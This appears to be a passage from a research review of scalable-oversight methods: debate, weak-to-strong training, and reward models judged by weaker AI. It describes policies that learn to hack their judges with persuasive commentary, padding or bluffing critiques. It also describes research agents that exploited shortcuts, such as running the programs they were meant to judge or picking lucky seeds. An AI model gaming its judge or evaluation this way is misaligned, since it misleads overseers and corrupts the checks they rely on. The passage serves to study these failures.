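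The judge may also have done little overseeing in the cooperative version. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so the models were settling the question between themselves. This works when the model with the right answer tends to convince the other. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on HLE, the model with the wrong answer usually convinced the one with the right answer, and accuracy was below 40%.

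This probably also explains why cooperation helped weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but fell behind by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge that accepts whatever the models agree on will score about the same however capable it is, while a better judge can learn more from a debate. Jiang and colleagues assume the models follow their instructions and reason honestly, so their method isn't designed for a model that tries to mislead its partner.

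### Why the results differ

Hidden evidence explains more of the pattern than anything else. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and Kenton and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared on tasks without one. In a broader sense, evidence was also hidden from the people judging factual claims, because they didn't know the facts and the debaters did. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment already knew most of the facts. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation themselves.

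Hidden information can't fully explain why debate helps, because Elasky and colleagues found gains of 7 to 16 points with nothing hidden from the judge. They argue that the critic has to know something useful that the judge doesn't, even if both see the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro got no benefit from debates between copies of itself, which fits this explanation.

But debate can fail even when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. Gemma 7B was far weaker than its debaters and did worse with their help than without it, and Gemma 3 4B's score fell 25 points after it read debates about science and technology. Debate seems to work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still strong enough to use what they say.

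The outcome therefore also depends on how the judge uses the arguments. The gpt-oss judge stopped checking when a critic appeared, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored correct refutations on the logic puzzles. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models have had very little practice judging debates compared with answering questions. If that's right, the experiments so far underestimate debate, and some training as a judge could change the results considerably.

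Whether a judge is human or AI may matter less than how much the judge knows beforehand. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, neither human nor AI judges could know the story, so both started at a similar disadvantage, and debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 percentage points. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not most AI judges, but the people started at 41% accuracy and most of the AI judges above 80%. A fair comparison of human and AI judges needs questions that are equally new to both.

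These results don't show how much each factor contributes, because no experiment varied the factors one at a time. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply with AI judges, using a single set of questions and separately varying whether a text is shown, how strong the critic is, and whether the judge must check each claim.

The dishonest side's skill is harder to vary. Developers train today's models to be honest, which may make them worse at defending a falsehood than a model that had learned to deceive. Michael's comparison of GPT-4 with human consultants suggests that such a difference in skill can change the result completely.

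### People judging strong models on expert-level exams

The experiments above cover three of the four combinations of judge and gap that matter most:

| Judge | Hidden text | Expert-level exam with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Large gains (Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues) | Little or no gain for most judges (Kenton and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues) |
| People | Gains with skilled debaters (Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues) | Not tested |

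No experiment has yet asked people without the relevant training to judge debates between strong current models on questions from GPQA or HLE. This setup would be the closest to the original purpose of debate. The most similar experiment is probably Recchia and colleagues' study of law, medicine and Lojban, in which some people read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before questioning the model. The planned tests found no significant benefit, but the model was weak and the two sides never replied to each other.

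AI judges are a poor guide to how people would judge the same debates. A small model that scores 25% on GPQA was still trained on text about the subject, and it may fail because it loses track of the argument. A careful person who knows no chemistry can follow the argument and notice when a debater avoids a question, but has no background knowledge to check the claims against. It's hard to predict which handicap is worse.

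The time required doesn't seem to be the obstacle. An experimenter needs about 350 independent judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. At about 11 minutes per judgment, the length of a session in Rahman and colleagues' study, two conditions would take roughly 130 hours. Even at the 35 minutes that GPQA's non-experts spent on each question, they would take about 410 hours, a quarter of the time Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent on research.

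Elasky and colleagues tested their free critic only with AI judges, on code and puzzles, so nobody knows whether people would check its claims or just accept them. The experiments with people compared debate only with assigned consultancy, not with a model that chooses its own answer and explains it. Without that comparison, even a large gain on an expert-level exam wouldn't show that debate helps people more than one honest explanation does.

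## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Critiques, decomposition and debate are meant to make an overseer's verdicts more accurate, while weak-to-strong generalization uses the verdicts as they are. A developer trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels (the answers attached to training questions), mistakes included, and hopes the model will become more accurate than the labels. This could work if the strong model has already learned most of what the task requires. Similarly, someone fluent in French can tell from a beginner's translations what the task is and do it without making the beginner's mistakes.

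### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI, using a small model in place of a human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on questions with true answers. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new questions.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true answers, to find out how well it could do.

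They then calculated the performance gap recovered, using the supervisor as the weak baseline. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% with the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
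| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences |

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but they recovered the least of the performance gap when predicting people's preferences, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They measured only how accurately the students predicted preferences and did not train a policy using the students as reward models.

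The largest improvement came from the confidence method. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the formula for the student's training target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

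The student's verdict counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, and α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives a claim a 40% chance of being true and the student classifies it as true, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 70%. Training then pulls the student towards 70% instead of 40%, so it can keep classifying the claim as true.

The confidence method backfires when the student is confidently wrong. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method raised the student's accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2%, but lowered it on yes-or-no reading questions from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%.

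### Why the student can outgrow its labels

Suppose a supervisor labels statements as true or false and gets a random 30% wrong. A strong model trained on these labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so the best it can do is tell true statements from false ones, which matches 70% of the labels. Now suppose the supervisor calls every long statement true. A model that learns this rule matches all the labels, so training favours it over a model that learns the truth.

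The rule the student learns also depends on what it can already represent. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. A probe trained on true answers was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. A new probe trained on true answers after the student had been fine-tuned on the weak labels reached 78%, so the flawed labels had made the true answers easier to extract from the student's activations.

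*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when during pretraining a model becomes able to outperform its weak supervisor. The researchers separately trained 154 pretraining snapshots of one seven-billion-parameter model and 317 of another on a one-billion-parameter model's judgments of which responses were more helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots failed to outperform their supervisor. Later ones did better, until their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

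The students' accuracy after training on weak labels closely followed how well a linear probe could read the right concept from the same snapshot. In one case, the probe's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation. But the students were also linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so a close relationship is unsurprising. The evidence would be stronger if the relationship also held for students whose weights were all trained.

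Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar result for a small two-layer network. Pretraining has narrowed the right concept down to a space of *s* dimensions, but not to a direction within that space. Training on weak labels finds the direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as *s*^1.5, whether the full input has ten thousand dimensions or a million.

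Awano and Suzuki also prove that the weakly supervised network keeps its other abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on true answers can erase related ones. But the weakly supervised network also trains on examples concentrated on the task, while the other trains on examples spread in every direction, so the difference can't be credited to the weak labels alone.

### When the student copies the mistakes

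With unlimited training data, a capable enough student would learn to predict its supervisor perfectly, errors included, and be no more accurate than it. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. But a developer needs true answers to find that point. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels lost 10 of those 15 points.

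Supervisors also make more systematic mistakes on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor. This is a serious problem for oversight, because people will most need help supervising a model on work unlike anything they have checked before.

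### Running the test on an expert-level exam

GPQA can be split into the 198 Diamond questions for testing and the other 250 for training. The weak supervisor labels the 250, the student trains on those labels, and the experimenter scores it on Diamond with the answer key. Only the comparison copy trains on the true answers to the 250 questions. Human non-experts could also supply the labels, but this would be a hard test because they would be right about a third of the time.

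The experimenter must also measure the student's accuracy before any training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports accuracies that show why, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and common sense. The supervisor was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 model with 14 billion.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap recovered, from the supervisor | Gain recovered, from the untrained student |
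|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 0% | |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 78% | 0% |
| Student, randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 97% | 87% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 100% | 101% |
| Student, true answers | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

For the third row, the usual measure is (86.0 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 97%, but the student would have scored 78% on it without seeing any labels. Measured from the student's starting score of 79.4, the weak labels provided (86.0 − 79.4) / (87.0 − 79.4), or 87%, of the benefit of true answers. That is still impressive, but true answers raised the score by only 7.6 points.

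The benefit may be too small to measure on GPQA. Plesner and colleagues' model gained six points on Diamond with correct rewards, which is within the margin of error for a single score. A larger exam such as SuperGPQA would be more suitable. Whatever the exam, at least one version of the experiment should use training and test questions that differ in subject or difficulty, because Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that success on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

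### Deciding which labels to trust

If some weak labels are much better than others, a developer can discard the worst. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. The network learns from MMLU questions with known correct answers, then rates the supervisor's answers to other exams. About 98% of the multiple-choice labels the network selected were correct.

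Students trained on the filtered labels did as well as students trained on true answers in five of eight pairings, significantly better in one and worse in two. Filtering helped less in mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.6% when trained on filtered labels from a supervisor that solved about 4% of the test problems. It reached 26.0% with randomly chosen labels from the same supervisor and 27.4% with true answers.

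The network performed worse when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. It also needs correct answers to somewhat similar questions. Developers could get these from easier questions that experts can still answer, but this would work only if the signs of a mistake are the same on harder questions.

Lang and colleagues also train the student to predict whether it knows an answer. The student uses its own label when it probably knows the answer and a smoothed version of the supervisor's label otherwise. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this recovered 65% of the gap on science questions and 15% on the yes-or-no reading questions, where the confidence method had lowered performance. This approach also needs true answers from another dataset.

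With several supervisors, the student can learn how much weight to give each one. Jeon and colleagues start training on examples where all the supervisors agree, then adjust the weights as the student improves. They report gains on unfamiliar data of 55% over the best alternative for images, 57% for text classification and 33% for preferences. The student usually gave most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which it was. But if all the supervisors share a mistake, the student will learn it from the examples they agree on.

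The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, point out that a student inherits only the errors it can learn. In their example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If it can learn only 1 of the supervisor's 5 units of error, it ends up at 3, and if it can learn 4 of them, it ends up at 6.

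In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they were structured. They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always reveal which supervisor is better. A few true answers can settle the choice, and the number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the student's size. These results cover only synthetic data and students that learn linearly, so nobody knows how large the effect is for language models.

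### How far a small model can stand in for a person

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. One is that human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A very capable language model trained on human writing will be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong, but it has had no comparable training in predicting what GPT-2 would say.

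Burns and colleagues' best evidence is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they were trained to match its labels. This is reassuring about small models as supervisors, but it may only mean that small models make odd mistakes that are hard to learn. Burns and colleagues also tested different kinds of artificial errors. Students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate, which supports that explanation, although the confidence method could still help when the errors were easy to imitate. Training students on non-experts' answers to an exam like GPQA would directly test whether they also avoid copying human errors.

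The other problem is that pretraining text already contains human-level answers. A student that does well on school science questions may be recalling something it read online, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. To address this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model pretrained without labels. The student far outperformed AlexNet, so a student can draw on knowledge it has never seen expressed as answers. However, people invented the image categories and can easily recognise them, which may not be true of superhuman knowledge.

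### Doing without outside labels

If the student already knows the answers, the supervisor's labels may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model search for the set of labels that makes most sense to it as a whole:

score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

A set of labels scores higher when the model can predict each label from all the others, and lower when the labels contradict each other in simple ways, such as marking two different answers to a maths problem correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could make every label predictable by giving them all the same value. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The model then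 trains on the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true answers) |
| Picking the better chatbot response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (true answers) |

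The blog task matters most for oversight because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so training on human labels would have limited the model's performance. However, the dataset is old and public, so the model may have seen parts of it in pretraining. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 using a reward model built without human labels. An automated grader rated it equal on average to an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

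The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. When the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, the model did no better than guessing. Coherent labels can also be false. A model could label statements by whether an educated person would believe them, and those labels would also be predictable and free of contradictions. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence that models don't do this, but people already know the truth about those misconceptions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model had understood the concept as intended.

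*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer coherent labels. When a few true answers are compatible with many possible rules, the safest choice is the rule that is simplest under the pretrained model. The method is semi-supervised because it still needs some true answers. Because the pretrained model determines which rule counts as simplest, the guarantee is limited by how accurately that model represents the world.

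### Letting AI agents look for a better method

One recent result combines weak labels with the student model's own assessment of coherence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to improve on existing methods. The task was to predict which chat responses people prefer, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

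One of their methods, which recovered 93%, searches the student's internals for a direction that consistently separates true from false. It then uses the weak labels to determine which end of the direction means "true" and which training examples to rely on.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could be chance. They suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

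Some of the agents' exploits had nothing to do with supervision. The researchers had removed all true answers from the agents' workspace, yet one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the student to pick it. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for the whole project.

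## Training a model on a weaker judge's verdicts

In weak-to-strong training, the student learns from labels the supervisor has already given, while in reinforcement learning the judge grades the policy's own answers, which change as training goes on.

### Why a good score on fixed answers isn't enough

Developers can test a judge before training on a collection of right and wrong answers. Suppose it approves only the 1% of wrong answers that are written in a certain style. A policy that learns to write every wrong answer in that style raises the false approval rate from 1% to 100% without any change to the judge.

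Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that this can happen even when the judge has the answer key. Their judges only had to decide whether a policy's final answer to a maths problem matched the correct one. Simple programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones, often because of the format ("180 minutes" instead of "3 hours"). The team had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected, which raised the trained policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

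Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to check answers better. On a fixed test, it recognised 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and its approvals became more reliable. But the fine-tuned checker was a worse source of reward. The policy trained on its verdicts reached a best score of only 55.6, and after about 450 training steps the policy's reward rose sharply while its real accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce answers that the checker approved even though they had no mathematical content.

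The original checker had similar weaknesses when the team tested it on deliberately worthless answers, but the policy never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find them. If so, a training run without reward hacking doesn't show that a judge will hold up against a stronger policy. A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning rejected nearly all the worthless answers and also held up in training.

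Judging is harder without an answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems, in a format that left it little room to reason. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel of three whose approval had to be unanimous still approved 55% of the wrong answers.

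Zhou found that the judge's false approval rate fell from 72% to 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer. But this remedy works only on problems the judge can solve. If a judge can answer just 30% of the questions on an expert-level exam, its own answer will usually be wrong, and it will reject most correct answers because they disagree with its own.

Results from outside mathematics suggest that a fixed test is still useful to a developer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges, one that agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

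The test is more useful if it includes the kinds of answer that training is likely to produce. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, which a computer can work out exactly. One judge checked only whether the reasons given were sufficient, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra ones. The model trained with this judge learned to list about eight reasons when three were enough. Its score from the judge reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

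Arunkumar and colleagues had tested that judge beforehand on explanations, some of them padded, and it had preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. Tests of this kind predicted how training would go wrong, but not how much damage it would do, because that varied too much between set-ups. They also depend on the experimenter thinking of padding before the policy learns to use it.

### Early debate training

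Debate is another defence, because an opponent can point out flaws a judge would miss. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. They trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, but it didn't rise when the team trained consultants instead.

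After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants quoted less. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two cases that consultants wrote separately, so refutation seems to have contributed little to their accuracy.

The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the training couldn't teach them to choose better ones. The judge was also probably the more capable model, although it couldn't see the story. The experiment showed that debate training could work, but it didn't test whether a weak judge could train a stronger model.

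### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human graders of RLHF with a model. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems resembling those of AIME, the American mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen, so it did not learn during the experiment. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

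Each debate had two roles, and the same model learned to play both:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

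Both could reason privately before writing. Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. A response without the required private reasoning section received a reward of −1.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with a policy trained on the true answers. In the debate and baseline runs, they used the answer key only to measure the results.

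Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can, whether or not his client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as the training makes Alice's solutions more accurate, because developers would use only her first answer.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. Invented numbers for 100 solutions at three points in training show how these fit together:

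| Stage | Right solutions | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 66 | 58 | 12 of 34 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Peak accuracy | 73 | 68 | 14 of 27 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Late | 68 | 67 | 28 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

Rising reward, falling accuracy and falling correlation are signs of reward hacking, but none is conclusive alone. Reward also rises when a policy improves, accuracy can fall because training has become unstable, and correlation can fall because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When all three appear together, the judge is very probably rewarding something other than correctness.

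The transcripts support this. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained commentary meant to sway the judge rather than solve the problem. The judge also became less thorough, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the reward rose less, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

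Reward hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Policies trained on the true answers earned noticeably less reward on new problems than on practised ones, but the gap was much smaller for policies trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because a weakness in the judge is much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of damage.

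Simpler defences failed. Policies hacked the judge faster when it had to choose between two solutions, and requiring solutions to be written as short numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary tests, debates against a critic that stayed fixed during training were no better than the baseline.

### How much of the gap debate closed

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
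| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with debate | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% corresponds to a gain of just over two percentage points, and the ceiling, set by training on true answers, comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if the real ceiling were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower.

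The weak baseline here is a policy that had already learned a good deal from the judge, measured when it performed best. If the policy started at about 66%, training with the judge alone produced roughly 59% of the improvement that training on true answers did, and training with debate produced 77%. So a policy may learn a lot even from a judge it can hack, provided someone stops the training before the hacking takes over.

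Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, though the debate runs had different word limits and one gave Bob different instructions.

The two methods also learned at different speeds. To keep debate stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning alone might have delayed the reward hacking. It's less likely to explain the higher peak, and accuracy in debate held up well after both players seemed to have stopped improving. A baseline run with the same learning rate would help settle this.

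### What the critic learned

Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless something restrains the players. Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make.

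With the limit, Bob often pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, which occasionally won him a few of the eight verdicts. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did. Instructing him to be honest rather than to find the strongest case against Alice made no difference, because his reward was the same.

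Some errors may take more than the permitted 150 words to explain. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. Bob improved only slowly, although a similar model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so. This suggests that critics may fail to pass on information they have, even when they are rewarded for helping the judge.

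The team also tested a much weaker judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict and had to answer in under fifty words. The policy hacked this judge faster, and Bob relied mostly on bluffing. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

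A model can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still approves right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but later, when faced with many false objections, approves only 40% and 10%. It now rejects most right solutions, but it is still 30 percentage points more likely to approve a right solution than a wrong one.

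Several design differences could explain why the critic behaved worse in that project. The project's starting model could already solve and judge most of the problems, which came from an easier dataset. The team also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave it room to improve. A critic that has to attack mostly correct solutions will find few real mistakes, so it gets more reward by inventing them. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they trained all of the policy's weights. Their strict word limit probably mattered too, since their critic dominated without one. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

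Competition mathematics may also make debate look more effective than it would be on other tasks. A judge can often check a disputed step in a proof for itself, but it is much harder to check whether a research plan is sensible. The task was also harder than necessary in one way, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. When Bob found a faulty step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was correct anyway.

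### The judge's quality or its distance from the policy?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The cause could be the gap in ability between the two, or just the judge's own poor judgment. If the gap is the cause, even an excellent judge will fail once policies are far enough ahead of it. If the judge's own quality matters more, developers can protect against reward hacking by improving the judge.

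In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang tried to separate the two explanations by training two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school maths problems. The training used verdicts from eight judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges had no answer key and gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

Wang measured a judge's quality before training by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one, if one of each is picked at random. This share is known as the AUC, and 0.5 means guessing. The distance between judge and policy was

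gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy. Damage was the increase in the false approval rate, as a share of the largest increase possible. If a judge goes from approving 16% of wrong answers to approving 47%, the damage is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In each, the first pairing has the larger gap. If a larger gap protects the judge, the policy should take longer to fool the judge in that pairing.

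| Policy and judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps until damage reached 0.5 | Later damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened both times, with the higher-AUC judge lasting longer even though its lead over its policy was smaller. Across all 12 pairings, later damage had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy (−0.80 to 0.34).

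This favours the judge's quality, but the evidence from the 12 pairings is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so they could be equal. The underlying problem is that the gap is calculated from the judge's AUC. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's logit minus one of two fixed numbers, −0.71 for the smaller policy and 0.45 for the larger, so the two measures rise and fall together except when the policy changes. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would.

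The study also didn't test the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind, where the judge is clearly weaker than its policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems (58.5%, against 61%). It also came from a different generation of models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A judge's size is a poor predictor of its quality across model families. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, damage was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, although within each family the larger judge was damaged less.

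These policies also learned little of use before they began fooling their judges. None gained more than four percentage points of accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead, the larger one gained about five points and the smaller one still showed no clear gain. Kenton and colleagues' policy learned a good deal from its judge before it began hacking, so the pace of hacking could depend on different factors in their case.

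Their test with a weakened judge also can't separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap between judge and policy, because weakening a judge lowers its quality and widens the gap at the same time. A better test would pair each of several judges with many policies, from well below the judge's level to far above it. If the gap matters, the same judge should fail sooner against stronger policies.

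## What exam results say about stronger models and work without an answer key

Researchers test oversight methods on current models and on questions with known answers, but developers will need these methods for more capable models and for work that has no answer key. An exam result is useful to developers only if it carries over to both, and showing that it carries over to one does little to show that it carries over to the other. For example, a method might keep working on exam questions as models improve but still fail on a month-long engineering project.

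### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a contest that either the overseer or the system it oversees must win, and give each side an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the overseer's score is *E*(O) and the overseen system's is *E*(S), the overseer wins with probability

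p = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(S) − *E*(O)) / 400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 24% when 200 points behind, and 9% when 400 points behind.

These scores measure skill at one particular contest. To predict how future models would do, Engels and colleagues linked them to general ability, *g*. They took this from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The link has three straight pieces:

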